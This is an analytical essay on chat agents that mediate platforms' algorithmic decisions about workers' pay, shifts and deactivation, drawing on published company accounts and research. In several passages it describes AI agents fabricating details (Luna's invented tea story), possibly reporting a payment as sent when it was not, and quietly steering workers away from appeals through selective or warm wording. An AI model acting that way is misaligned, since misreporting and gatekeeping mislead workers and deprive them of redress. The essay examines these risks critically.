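# Chat Agents That Deliver Algorithmic Management Decisions: Pay, Scheduling, Deactivation and the Right to Appeal

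## How software manages workers, and where a chat agent comes in

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job, including assigning work, setting pay, and rating, scheduling, disciplining and dismissing workers. Ride-hailing and food delivery companies made it familiar, and their drivers may work for years without a human boss. Similar software now draws up rosters in shops and assigns tasks in factories and hospitals. The software need not use artificial intelligence. A fixed formula that sets this week's shifts from last year's sales counts, as does a machine-learning model that predicts which driver will accept a trip.

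*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, lists the usual features of algorithmic management: continuous monitoring, ongoing assessment, automatic implementation of decisions, low transparency, and dealing with a system instead of a human. That system now sometimes includes a chat agent, a program built on a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) that talks with workers by text or speech and may look up records or take actions. Uber (2026) tells drivers and delivery people in its privacy notice that it may use generative AI tools for customer support.

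A platform is a company whose app matches workers with paid tasks, such as rides or deliveries. The *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention* (2026) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, defines a digital labour platform as organising or facilitating work "using automated decision-making systems". Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes the convention as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for such work, though it will bind only the states that ratify it.

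Deactivation is the temporary or permanent blocking of a worker's access to a platform, in effect suspension or dismissal. *FareShare* (2025), a paper on a tool for contesting deactivations, uses the word in this broad sense, but companies often define it more narrowly. In Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), a deactivation is a permanent loss of access. In Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), it normally means a loss of access for at least three consecutive days. In most places, Uber treats a failed background check as a "loss of eligibility, not a deactivation", so the driver cannot work but also cannot use the appeal process in the app.

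### A fare that differs from yesterday's

In a hypothetical case, the Uber app offers a London driver £14 for a trip across town on Tuesday evening and £11 for the same trip at the same time on Wednesday. Some years ago, the driver could have checked both amounts. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber first priced British trips by distance and duration and kept a fixed share, initially 20% and later 25%. In early 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently.

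Uber's *Upfront Fares, explained* lists the data used to set a fare. Some describe the trip, such as its estimated length and the pickup and drop-off points. Others describe current demand, including how busy both ends of the trip are and how likely the driver is to get another job quickly. The rest are historical, such as which areas have paid well at which times of day. The driver sees a single fare, along with the trip's destination, time and distance, and can accept or decline. Uber describes no human step in setting an individual fare, and the correction for an unexpected traffic jam is also automatic.

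Binns and colleagues tested whether an experienced Uber driver could still guess what a trip will pay. They used records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers, who had obtained the files from Uber under their data protection rights. They trained simple statistical models on one year's trips, with over 60 variables for each trip, and used them to predict pay in the next year. They measured accuracy with R-squared, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Pay then became predictable again, with a model trained on 2023 scoring 0.89 on 2024.

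So the new fares do follow patterns, and Binns and colleagues allow that drivers may learn them in time, but drivers' knowledge of the old fares was of little use in the first year. Drivers also could not see what the passenger paid, so they could not work out Uber's cut of a given trip. The drivers in the sample volunteered and may have had more trouble with Uber than most, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on predictability from that of other changes in the same period.

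### A week with less work

The same driver now has a poor week, with fewer offers for the usual hours online, because of how the system matched drivers with riders. According to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, the closest driver used to get each request immediately. The system now waits a few seconds, groups nearby drivers and riders into a batch, and pairs them to reduce the average wait. In Uber's illustration, the combined wait of two riders falls from eleven minutes to eight. Location counts most, but vehicle type, traffic and airport queues also matter. The driver nearest to a rider may therefore not get the request.

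Research with Uber's American rival Lyft shows in more detail how that can happen. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I*, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) study a platform that sends one request to several drivers at once, because many offers go unanswered. Each possible pairing of driver and request has a match score, which depends on distance, price and other features, and each driver has a probability of accepting. The software must choose which drivers to notify.

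Suppose the first driver to accept gets the trip. Driver A has a match score of 10 and accepts half the time. Driver B has a score of 2 and accepts nine times in ten. If the platform notifies only A, the expected score is 5. If it notifies both, and each is equally likely to answer first when both want the trip, the expected score drops to 4.1, because B often takes a trip that A would have taken. The platform therefore does better to leave B out. If it instead waits for all the answers and picks the best, notifying both gives 5.9, so it includes B. The numbers are made up, but Ekbatani and colleagues establish the effect. Their paper presents a model, tested partly on instances calibrated with Lyft data, and Lyft's live system may differ. Still, the paper shows that a driver can miss an offer even though no person or program has judged the driver's work to be bad.

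Matching sends offers to some drivers and not others, and Uber mentions no person in the process. A driver can have a slow week because many offers went to other drivers, even though nobody decided that they should have one. There may be no single record of this to look up.

Drivers form their own theories about how the software treats them. One driver in the British study wondered, after turning down two trips, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" Workers interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* said orders slowed just as they neared a bonus threshold, and believed this was deliberate. Neither study shows that the software works this way. The cause could also be more ordinary, such as too many drivers competing for jobs. In most months since 2023, the British drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers, and several of them blamed an influx of new drivers.

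Ratings may also affect the work a driver is offered, but Uber's documents don't give drivers a clear answer. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) reports that complaints and satisfaction scores affect couriers' income and future orders on food delivery platforms. Uber lists ratings among the data it uses for a group of services that includes matching. Its fuller description of matching leaves ratings out, apart from bad experiences that a particular driver and rider have reported about each other, and Uber adds that the factors may vary by location.

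### A blocked account

Software can also play a part in locking a driver out of the app. The data that can lead to this are far more varied than those used to set a fare. They include identity documents, selfies that the app compares with the profile photo, background checks, rider complaints, phone-sensor readings that suggest speeding, and the average of the last 500 ratings. Uber also monitors location, payments and app use for unusual behaviour. The software may flag the case to a member of staff, require a new selfie, limit the account or send a warning.

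People take part in these decisions, but how early depends on the trigger. When the checks flag a document or photo, specialised support agents review it by hand before any deactivation. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides for officials in Minnesota, states that support agents review every consumer complaint and that people review the "vast majority" of account access decisions. It is less clear whether anyone reviews suspicious patterns of use before Uber acts. Uber reserves the right to limit access when it detects potential fraud, and its privacy notice mentions no manual check beforehand. Uber promises that a real person evaluates every appeal.

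Something as ordinary as a new phone may trigger a deactivation. Gregory Hardin, who drove for Uber for about two years, told Walk-Morris (2026), in *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, that the company flagged his account after he logged in from a new iPhone and deactivated it two weeks after he bought the phone. Uber may have recorded a different reason. Walk-Morris also reports city data from Chicago, where fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hailing platforms were back on them. That share includes drivers who never appealed, so it does not show how often appeals succeed.

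### The same thing in a shop

Software can also manage workers who don't work through a platform. For example, an hourly employee in a clothes shop may have a contract and a supervisor but get their shifts from scheduling software. Such software typically builds a roster from a forecast of how busy the shop will be and the hours each person can work. A supervisor may correct the roster before it goes out or publish it unchanged. *Counting Hours, Counting Losses* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues, 2025) cites older press reporting that employees on algorithmic schedules rarely learned their hours more than three days before the working week began.

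In *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports a survey of workers in every member state. About 24% had their working time allocated automatically, and 21% had their tasks allocated that way. A few systems also cancel shifts based on performance scores.

Other estimates are much higher. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers, in which 90% of American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey counted a firm as an adopter if it used tools for any of 15 purposes, such as tracking work time, and the OECD attributes the high totals to this breadth. Tools that penalize poor performance were much rarer, at 14%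 across all the countries. Among the managers, 28% reported that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% that they could not follow the software's logic.

The shop worker and the driver may face similar software but have quite different legal protection. The shop worker, unlike the driver, can also usually find a supervisor to ask.

### Decision, delivery, explanation, review

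Each of these decisions involves four steps. The decision is the outcome, such as £11, no offer, a blocked account or a Saturday shift. Delivery is how the outcome reaches the worker, including the channel, wording, tone, timing and options offered. The explanation gives the specific reasons and facts behind the outcome, which a general policy statement or a kind tone does not supply. The review is a second look that can change the outcome. It counts as human review only if a person sees the evidence and has the authority to reverse the decision.

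Companies tend to combine delivering a decision with explaining it. In one sentence of its Colorado policy, Uber promises to be "clear, empathetic, and consistent" in its communications and "specific and transparent" about its reasons, except where that would put other users at risk. Empathy is part of delivery, while giving specific reasons is part of explanation, so a company could fully keep the first promise and still break the second.

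The table sets out the steps for the four cases. The first three rows follow Uber's own documents.

| Decision | Delivery | Explanation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare offer | An offer on the phone | A general list of factors | A contact link for questions |
| Thin week | None; fewer offers arrive | A general list of factors | A contact link for questions |
| Blocked account | A message in the app | The reason for the deactivation | An appeal in the app, which a person evaluates |
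| Shop shift | A roster, perhaps days before the week starts | Whatever the employer gives | Usually the supervisor |

Drivers get both a stated reason and a formal appeal only when their account is blocked. In some places Uber's staff will also review other automated decisions on request, but most drivers who want to question a low fare or a quiet week go through a support channel, which is where a company would put a chat agent.

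A chat agent can be used at any of the last three steps. At delivery, it tells the driver that the account is blocked and may apologize. At the explanation step, the driver might ask why Wednesday's fare was lower. An agent with access to the trip record might give the actual reason, while an agent without it can only list general factors, however fluently. At the review step, the agent might take down the driver's story, ask for dashcam footage and write the summary that a reviewer reads. Uber rules out appeals judged "by automated systems alone", which still allows this kind of help.

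Sometimes the agent also handles the first step, making decisions as well as passing them on. For example, it may be able to restore an account once a new selfie matches, or refuse to correct a fare. This can all happen in one conversation and in the same friendly tone, so the worker may have no way of knowing which step they have reached.

Such an agent is pleasant mostly because of how it delivers decisions. Warm delivery expresses understanding, concern or regret, whatever the decision or the reasons given. Workers appeal, or formally ask for a decision to be reviewed and changed, only if they think it is worth the trouble. Does a warm manner lead fewer workers to appeal, including those whose accounts or pay the software got wrong? And what should regulators, unions and the companies themselves require of a chat agent that stands between a worker and a decision?

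## What chat agents do today between platforms and their workers

DoorDash, an American food delivery company, has published an unusually detailed account of the chat agent that supports its couriers, *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024). An older automated system followed fixed paths and could resolve only a small share of problems quickly. Couriers could also consult help articles, but the right one was hard to find and slow to read, and all of them were in English. DoorDash therefore built an agent that uses the articles to write a reply to each courier.

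### From a question to a reply

Suppose a courier arrives at a closed restaurant and sends three messages, asking whether the address is right, reporting that the door is locked, and asking about pay for the trip. A language model first writes a short summary of the problem from the conversation. The software uses the summary to find similar past cases and retrieves the help articles that resolved them. A model then writes a reply based on the articles, the summary and the conversation.

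Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, because the model writes from documents that the software has just retrieved. Without them, it would rely on its training data, which may include old or mistaken posts about DoorDash from sites such as Reddit and Quora. Jia and colleagues report that such material sometimes got into the agent's replies anyway, and that the replies sounded natural enough for couriers to miss the mistake. The summary can also cause mistakes. If it leaves out the question about pay, the search may return the wrong article, and the agent then answers a different question in equally natural language.

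Before the courier sees a reply, a guardrail (software that screens what a model writes) checks it. A program that needs little computing power first compares the reply with passages of the articles and approves it if they match closely. If they don't, a second language model judges whether the reply is supported by the articles, fits the conversation and complies with company policy. When a reply fails, the software can generate another or transfer the courier to a member of staff. Jia and colleagues recommend the transfer, since few replies fail and each retry adds delay. They credit the guardrail with cutting hallucinations (statements the model made up) by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%, but they don't report the counts behind these percentages.

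This guardrail checks the reply against the articles. Jia and colleagues describe no check against the courier's own records, so a reply can pass and still be wrong about that courier. For example, an article might correctly explain that pay is lower when a restaurant cancels an order, while this courier's pay is missing because of a software fault.

DoorDash has since automated part of writing the articles. *A scalable LLM approach to enhancing chatbot knowledge with user-generated content* (Luo, Jia and Xie, 2025) describes a system that starts with chats the agent failed to handle and passed to staff. Software converts a summary of each chat into a list of numbers, so that similar problems get similar numbers, and measures how close the chat is to existing groups. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, which DoorDash sets between 0.70 and 0.90, the chat joins the closest group. Otherwise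 it starts a new one. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, a chat that scores 0.82 against its closest group, "How can I raise my rating?", would join that group.

A language model then sorts the groups into those that need action, such as a courier asking what to do about a late delivery, and those that only need information, such as "How do ratings work?" For the information groups, the model drafts an article from examples of how staff answered, and specialists review the draft before the agent can use it. DoorDash tested the new articles by giving them to some users but not others. On certain common topics, 78% of chats went to staff among users without the new articles, compared with 43% among users with them.

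Luo and colleagues present this as the agent answering questions that it used to pass on to a person, and for many questions that is probably right. But a courier who asks how ratings work may be curious, or may have just received a rating that looks wrong. A good general article satisfies the curious courier, but it may also end the chat for the courier with the questionable rating, who would previously have reached a person able to look at it.

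### Lyft's assistant

Lyft's agent can also look up a driver's account and act on it. According to Lyft (2025), if a driver writes, "My earnings aren't showing up," the agent can already see that the driver has just finished three rides, check the payment history and take action to fix the problem. Drivers previously had to choose from hundreds of categories in a menu and start again if they picked the wrong one.

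An agent with access to records can find out what happened to a particular driver's money, unlike one that has only articles. But it can also make changes, which adds a risk. In 2024, DoorDash's engineers listed making the model's actions match its words as a challenge. An agent might tell a driver that it has sent a missing payment when the instruction to the payment system failed or was never sent. A driver who believes the message has no reason to contact support again until the money fails to arrive.

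Lyft built the assistant on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The fullest account of the project is Anthropic's *Lyft reduces customer support time by 87% with Claude*, which is marketing material but is specific about why Lyft wanted the agent and how it chose one. In 2023, more people were contacting Lyft's support than ever before. Riders and drivers waited 30 to 40 minutes, and some staff handled three or four chats at once, often copying and pasting replies.

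Lyft tested several models for accuracy and tone, and according to Anthropic the personality "proved decisive". Lyft wanted an agent that was confident and capable "but warm and genuine". Lyft began with drivers, whose questions about joining the platform depend on their region, and later gave the agent harder cases, including riders' disputes over charges. Elyse Hovanesian, who leads Lyft's work on AI in support, told Anthropic that customers were "conversing more and opening up" and that this helped Lyft solve their problems.

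Hovanesian's remark is an impression, not based on a count, but it is plausible. A driver who writes more may mention a detail that proves the fare was wrong, or may admit something that counts against them. Neither company has published what the agent does with such details, or whether drivers who share more are more likely to get their money.

The software routes safety concerns, complex disputes and "situations needing empathy" to people, along with a summary written by the model. Lyft chose the agent partly for its warmth, but it wants people to handle the cases that need empathy most. Unless the driver asks for a person, the software has to recognise those cases.

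### Uber's assistant and its Review Center

Uber Assistant is closer to an adviser than a help desk. OpenAI (2026), whose models Uber uses, describes it as a tool that summarises earnings trends and maps of demand to help drivers decide where and when to work. Drivers can ask whether the airport is worth the trip or whether to switch to deliveries at lunchtime. They can also ask, "Why did my earnings look different today?" By May 2026, Uber had opened test versions to hundreds of thousands of American drivers.

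The software sends each question to a specialised system, so questions about earnings and questions about joining the platform can go to different systems. Small, fast models handle simple tasks and larger ones handle harder questions. This also keeps costs down because the small models are cheaper, according to *Uber's AI Knows the City Before Your Driver Does* (PYMNTS). A layer called AI Guard screens both the driver's messages and the replies.

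The question about earnings is hard to answer well because the cause could be low demand, a change in where the driver worked, or Uber's software offering fewer trips or lower fares. The earnings trends and heatmaps that OpenAI describes would help with the first two, but OpenAI doesn't mention access to the reasons behind an individual fare or match. Without that access, an assistant could truthfully tell the driver that the afternoon was quiet and leave out any effect of Uber's own decisions.

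In February, Gilbert (2026) reported in *Uber and gig workers' rights group clash over AI agent pilot* that a British campaign group had called the plan to launch the assistant for American drivers "damaging and disturbing". Uber expects it to help drivers, especially new ones, who might otherwise need hundreds of trips to learn how the platform works. Uber also found that experienced drivers kept returning with more questions. The advice may well help new drivers, but it comes from the company that sets the fare and gains when drivers go where riders are waiting.

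Uber handles blocked accounts through a separate channel, the Review Center. Before blocking an account, Uber tries to warn the driver about certain reports that could affect access, and the driver can reply in the app. Where the law and the app allow it, drivers can record audio and video of trips and submit the recording. Uber will pay for an independent drug test if a driver wants to contest a claim of impairment. It may take away only one type of work, such as alcohol deliveries. A driver who has lost access, even to one type of work, can request a review, explain what happened and upload files.

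Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the United States, gives an example involving location data. If a driver's position seems to jump across the city, the software may flag it as a faked GPS signal, and the review team sees what triggered the flag. If the team restricts the account, the driver can send evidence of a mistake. When a driver requests a review of a deactivation, a support specialist examines the request and any files before making a final decision. As described, this process meets the test for human review.

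Drivers' groups dispute that the process works this well. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI*, based on a survey of 727 deactivated drivers, describes a "broken appeals process". Uber's descriptions of the Review Center don't mention Uber Assistant or any other chat agent. A driver can thus ask questions in ordinary language in one place but have to use forms and buttons in another to challenge a decision. Whether a driver goes on to the second may depend on what the assistant tells them.

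### Agents that manage staff directly

The best-known agent with authority over employees is Luna, which is built on Claude and runs a shop in San Francisco. In April 2026, the research company Andon Labs gave it a budget of $100,000 and told it to open the shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Moneywise reports that Luna can watch employees through security cameras, and that it updated the staff handbook after seeing one of them on a phone while the shop was quiet.

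An employee working under Luna, an AI store manager, arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) reports that Luna's handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna had lost track of the handbook. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes months of warnings and extra training that had no effect on the employee's contract. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

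Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. A colleague who still works in the shop told Pirate Wires (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a boss. Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, a protection that app-based couriers usually lack.

Andon Labs has run a similar experiment in a Stockholm café with an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini model. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds that Mona sends staff instructions over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was told to be friendly and easygoing. Like Luna, it forgets things, and it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for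 a café with a handful of employees. A worker could lose their job if an agent forgot a promise about their shifts or a warning it had already given.

These are experiments by one company, and they don't show how common such agents are. In offices, managers may consult AI without the worker ever talking to it. Gilman (2025) discusses the possibility that managers are asking AI tools whether to fire someone. The worker would then hear the decision from a person and might never learn that an agent was involved.

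Fortune (2022) reported that Amazon dismissed Cusick, a warehouse worker and union organiser, after a dispute over when a leave ended. Cusick said that a staff member at the company's employee resource centre had approved leave until April 29. Amazon's records showed the leave ending on April 26, and the company treated the absence after that date as job abandonment. No chat agent was involved, but one that answers questions about leave could cause the same kind of dispute if its answers differ from management's. A transcript might settle the dispute if the worker can get a copy.

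### Messenger, explainer, gatekeeper, decider

Chat agents play four roles in a platform's decisions about its workers. A messenger passes on a decision that a person or another system has made. An explainer gives the reasons for it. A gatekeeper controls whether a worker reaches a person who can help. A decider makes or changes the decision. One agent can play all four roles.

A chat agent could tell a driver that they have lost access to airport trips because of a complaint, and that many drivers regain access within a few weeks, without mentioning that the driver can request a review. Both statements are accurate, and the agent has made no decision about the complaint. But the driver now has a reason to wait and hasn't been told about the review, so the choice of what to include may determine whether anyone looks at the complaint again.

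The hard case for an explainer is a question it can't answer. If the London driver asks about Wednesday's lower fare, an agent without the trip record might reply that fares fall when demand is lower. A guardrail would approve this reply because the help pages list demand as a factor, but the agent can't see why Wednesday's fare was lower and should say so.

Language models can have trouble giving that answer. Moneywise recounts a phone interview in which Luna told an NBC reporter why a particular tea suited the shop, which doesn't sell tea. Minutes later, Luna apologized by email and admitted to "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". A worker who keeps asking why their pay has changed applies the same kind of pressure.

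A chat agent can keep a worker from appealing without refusing anything. Suppose a courier writes that a customer's complaint is a lie and that they weren't working that day, but doesn't use the word "appeal" or ask for a person. The agent expresses sympathy, explains how complaints affect ratings and asks whether it can help with anything else, and the courier leaves. That response would be adequate if the message were only a question about complaints. I would count it as a challenge, because the courier disputed a specific fact. On that reading, the agent turned the courier away without either of them noticing.

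Luna does not fit clearly into the decider role. Andon Labs announced that an AI boss had fired a human, but people at the company prompted the review, suggested the question and approved the answer, so one could also say that Luna only advised. Luna also recommended that a person deliver the news in a conversation, which makes the human the messenger and the agent closer to the decider. A useful test is whether the people who approved the dismissal looked at the evidence and could realistically have said no. The published accounts show that they reviewed the recommendation, but not how closely. The same test applies to a support worker who approves an agent's recommendations all day.

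### One chat about missing pay

A courier who has finished three deliveries might find that only two have been paid, leaving £8 missing. The courier opens a chat, and the agent acts as a messenger when it checks the account and reports that the third payment is on hold. When the courier asks why, the agent finds in the record that the phone's location at drop-off didn't match the customer's address. It is now acting as an explainer, and a good one, because it gives the actual reason for the hold.

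The courier replies that the entrance to the flats is on the next street and asks to speak to someone. The agent acts as a gatekeeper when it apologises, warns that staff are busy and offers to look into it right away. The courier agrees and sends a photo of the door. The agent then becomes a decider when it rejects the photo as proof of delivery and sets a goodwill payment of £4. The courier is tired and accepts the offer.

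The agent was as friendly when it rejected half of the claim as when it only passed on the news. The courier may think the agent did its best against a strict system, although by the end the agent was applying the rules itself. The location mismatch may also stay on the account, and a platform that watches for faked locations could later count it against the courier, who thought the matter was closed.

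### What counts as resolved

The company would probably record this chat as a success, with the problem resolved in a few minutes and no staff time used. Lyft's main claim for its assistant is that average resolution time fell by 87%, with more than half of requests resolved in under three minutes. Neither Lyft nor Anthropic defines "resolved". It could mean that the agent closed the chat, the driver stopped replying, the driver confirmed the problem was fixed, or the driver didn't contact support again within some number of days.

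The starting point for the 87% is also unclear. Anthropic describes waits of 30 to 40 minutes in one place and 5 to 10 minutes in another. The 87% figure appears in both Anthropic's announcement of the partnership and Lyft's account from December 2025, although drivers' use of the assistant grew by 70% that year, so it may come from a single comparison rather than a running average. The growth may mean that drivers prefer AI when they have a choice, as Lyft says, but use would also grow if Lyft put the agent in front of more drivers.

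The definition of "resolved" matters most when workers give up. Suppose 100 couriers contact an agent about missing pay. It corrects the pay of 60 and correctly tells 10 that they are owed nothing. Another 20 are owed money but get a general answer and leave. The last 10 go to staff. The agent resolved 90 cases if "resolved" means closed without staff, but only 70 if it means that the courier got the right result. The 20 cases that make up the difference are unappealed errors, wrong decisions that stand because nobody challenged them.

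Judging agents by resolution time rewards the same mistake. If a chat with the agent takes 3 minutes and a case with staff takes 30, the average across the 100 couriers is 5.7 minutes. If the agent had recognised the 20 couriers who were owed money and passed them to staff, the average would have risen to 11.1 minutes. A manager who looked only at resolution time would conclude that the better agent was worse. These numbers are invented, but the same effect arises whenever giving up is quicker than getting help.

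Speed still matters. A driver who is locked out before the Friday evening rush needs an answer quickly, and many requests, such as how to replace an expired licence, involve no dispute. DoorDash also has staff read random transcripts and uses another model to grade replies for accuracy, relevance and other qualities. Those checks cover what the agent wrote. To learn whether the agent got the outcome right, DoorDash would also have to compare a sample of closed chats with the pay records, or test the agent with simulated workers whose accounts contain known errors.

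The company currently runs the agent, holds the records and decides when to call a case resolved. It could ask the courier with the £4 to confirm that the problem was fixed, which would at least give the worker a say. But the courier might well press yes because the agent was polite, the chat was short, and they may not know that anyone could have approved the full £8.

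## What a warm message adds to a decision and what it leaves unchanged

The agent that offered the courier £4 also apologised, which made its delivery warm. Warm delivery depends only on the wording, so a notice that expresses regret is warm even if it leaves the driver furious. Researchers often define warmth by its effect instead. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to infer good intentions. That definition suits an experiment with raters, but a company or regulator needs to classify messages before anyone has reacted to them.

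### Respect, apology and advocacy

Respecting workers means taking their time, income and side of the story seriously, which a company can do in a blunt notice. Uber's 2023 slides for Minnesota's labour department list "Respect and empathy" among the company's principles for deactivation, but the only item under that heading is to resolve issues within a reasonable time and, whenever possible, tell people how long it will take. Uber could do this with a one-line notice that expresses no feeling, but not with a sympathetic message that arrives three weeks late. A driver who read only the heading would expect sympathy, but speed is probably worth more to a driver who can't earn until the case closes.

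An apology accepts responsibility for a wrong. "We're sorry you're going through this" expresses regret without admitting fault, so it only adds warmth. "We blocked your account by mistake and will pay you for the three days you lost" is an apology, and it improves the worker's position because it admits the error and offers some compensation.

An advocate argues on the worker's behalf. Uber's slides describe how a local non-profit, Somali Community Resettlement Services, can contact the review team directly and add context and documents to a driver's file. By September 2023, it had submitted 51 cases, and Uber had restored around 12% of the accounts, or about six. The slides don't give the rate for drivers who appealed alone, so it is hard to tell how much the non-profit's help affected the outcomes. A chat agent that writes "I'm on your side" but can't add anything to the file is not an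 advocate.

### One notice, four versions

Suppose a driver in Leeds buys a new phone and leaves the old one at home with the app still open. An imaginary platform's software detects two phones online under one account, which Uber's slides list as a possible sign of fraud, and the platform blocks the account. It could word its message to the driver in four ways, each ending with "You can request a review in the app within 30 days."

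The first notice is cold and gives no specific reason:

> We have deactivated your account because your activity broke our Community Guidelines.

The second is warm and just as vague:

> We're so sorry to bring you this news. We know how much driving means to you and your family, and we understand how worrying this must be. We have had to deactivate your account because your activity broke our Community Guidelines. Thank you for all you have done for our riders.

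The third is cold but specific:

> We have deactivated your account because two phones were online under it on Tuesday 3 March, from 18:02 to 18:40. One was an iPhone in the city centre and the other a Samsung in Harehills. This counts as account sharing under our rules. We have attached the login record.

The fourth opens with "We're sorry to bring you this news, and we know it may be worrying," and then continues exactly like the third.

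| Notice | What the driver learns | What the driver can check | What the driver can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no reasons | The account is blocked over some rule | Nothing specific | Request a review and guess what to send |
| Warm, no reasons | The same, plus an expression of regret | Nothing specific | Request a review and guess what to send |
| Cold, with reasons | The rule, the date, the times, the phones and the places | Where each phone was at those times | Request a review with the receipt for the new phone and proof that the old one was at home |
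| Warm, with reasons | The same, plus an expression of regret | Where each phone was at those times | Request a review with the same receipt and proof |

The second notice is about four times as long as the first but gives the driver no more information to use in an appeal. According to Uber's slides, the company overturns a deactivation when the driver supplies "new and relevant" information, when Uber made an error, or when the rider who complained has a habit of reporting drivers to get refunds. To supply new information, the driver has to know what the reviewer already has. Both notices are vague, so this driver might upload dashcam footage of a trip nobody complained about and never mention the phone.

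The warm wording may still be worth including. A driver who has just lost their income could find the third notice humiliating, and one more sentence costs the company nothing. But warm phrases can suggest things the company didn't intend. "Thank you for all you have done" sounds like a goodbye, so the driver may take the decision as final even though the next sentence offers a review.

### How people rate a machine's sympathy

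Language models are good at writing warm messages. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared how three models and people with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters gave the human replies an average empathy score of 3.71 and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite one review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average, and another in which 13 of 15 studies did.

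The models scored well with formulaic replies that restated what the person had written, told them their feelings were reasonable, and then gave advice or information. GPT-4 Turbo restated the problem in every reply and validated the person's feelings in 90% of them, but it asked a question in only about 6% and never offered to help. In a second set of replies, newer models gave advice less often but still restated and validated almost every time.

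An agent can restate and validate a person's concerns using only their message. It could tell a driver, "It sounds like you're worried about making rent, and anyone would be," without access to the account, the trip record or the reason for the block. The models rarely asked the questions that would help, such as whether the driver had recently changed phones.

People also rate the sympathy highly when they know an AI wrote it, though perhaps a little less so. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found across four experiments with 556 participants that people preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders, including when they knew who had written each one. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, however, readers rated medical advice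 about a quarter of a standard deviation less empathic when its label named an AI instead of a human author.

The penalty for an AI label may depend on the setting. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate relationship advice. Advice written by GPT-4 scored 4.13 out of 5 for quality when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI. The difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and both scores were higher than those for human-written advice. The researchers had chosen the AI texts that earlier readers found most human, which might have reduced the label's effect.

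People still tend to choose a human over an AI for empathy. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose a human or an AI to respond to an upsetting situation. Across the first three studies, they picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, but when they picked the AI, they rated its reply as more empathetic and felt more heard. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes the same paradox in the wider literature.

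These studies have an important limit when applied to blocked accounts. Participants read about a break-up, a death or an illness that the writer of the reply had not caused. A platform's chat agent speaks for the company that blocked the account, so a driver may react quite differently to "I understand how worrying this must be."

### When the machine is the manager

Research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology comes closer to this situation. In *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management*, Li and Bitterly (2024) surveyed 400 food delivery riders in two Chinese cities. For half of them, software assigned orders, imposed fines and decided dismissals. The other half used the same kind of app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, corrected unfair assignments and helped riders challenge automatic penalties.

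The riders rated their management on a seven-point scale. Those managed by software alone gave it 3.44 for benevolence (how kind, warm and caring it seemed) and 3.62 for trust, while those who also had human managers gave it 4.90 and 4.33. When the researchers adjusted for 19 other differences, including income, training and time in the job, the gaps in benevolence and trust shrank but remained, while the gaps in perceived ability and integrity disappeared, according to the study's *Online Supplement*.

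The survey alone can't show that riders want warmth. They weren't randomly assigned to a type of management, and the human managers did more than sound kind. A rider could reasonably call a manager caring for acting as an advocate, such as by getting a fine cancelled.

Li and Bitterly therefore ran experiments that held the manager's behaviour constant. They asked 400 American employees to imagine delivering food under either an AI system or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring, and the employees trusted the AI less. Other studies, with over 1,500 American employees, varied how much empathy the situation called for. In one, an employee requests leave for a bereavement or an ordinary absence, and the manager approves it in both cases. The bereavement email offers condolences and adds, "Your job will be waiting for you when you return". The wording was the same whether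 the sender was an AI or a person. According to HKUST, participants objected more to an AI manager when the leave was for a bereavement. After an imagined traffic accident, they became more eager to switch to a human manager.

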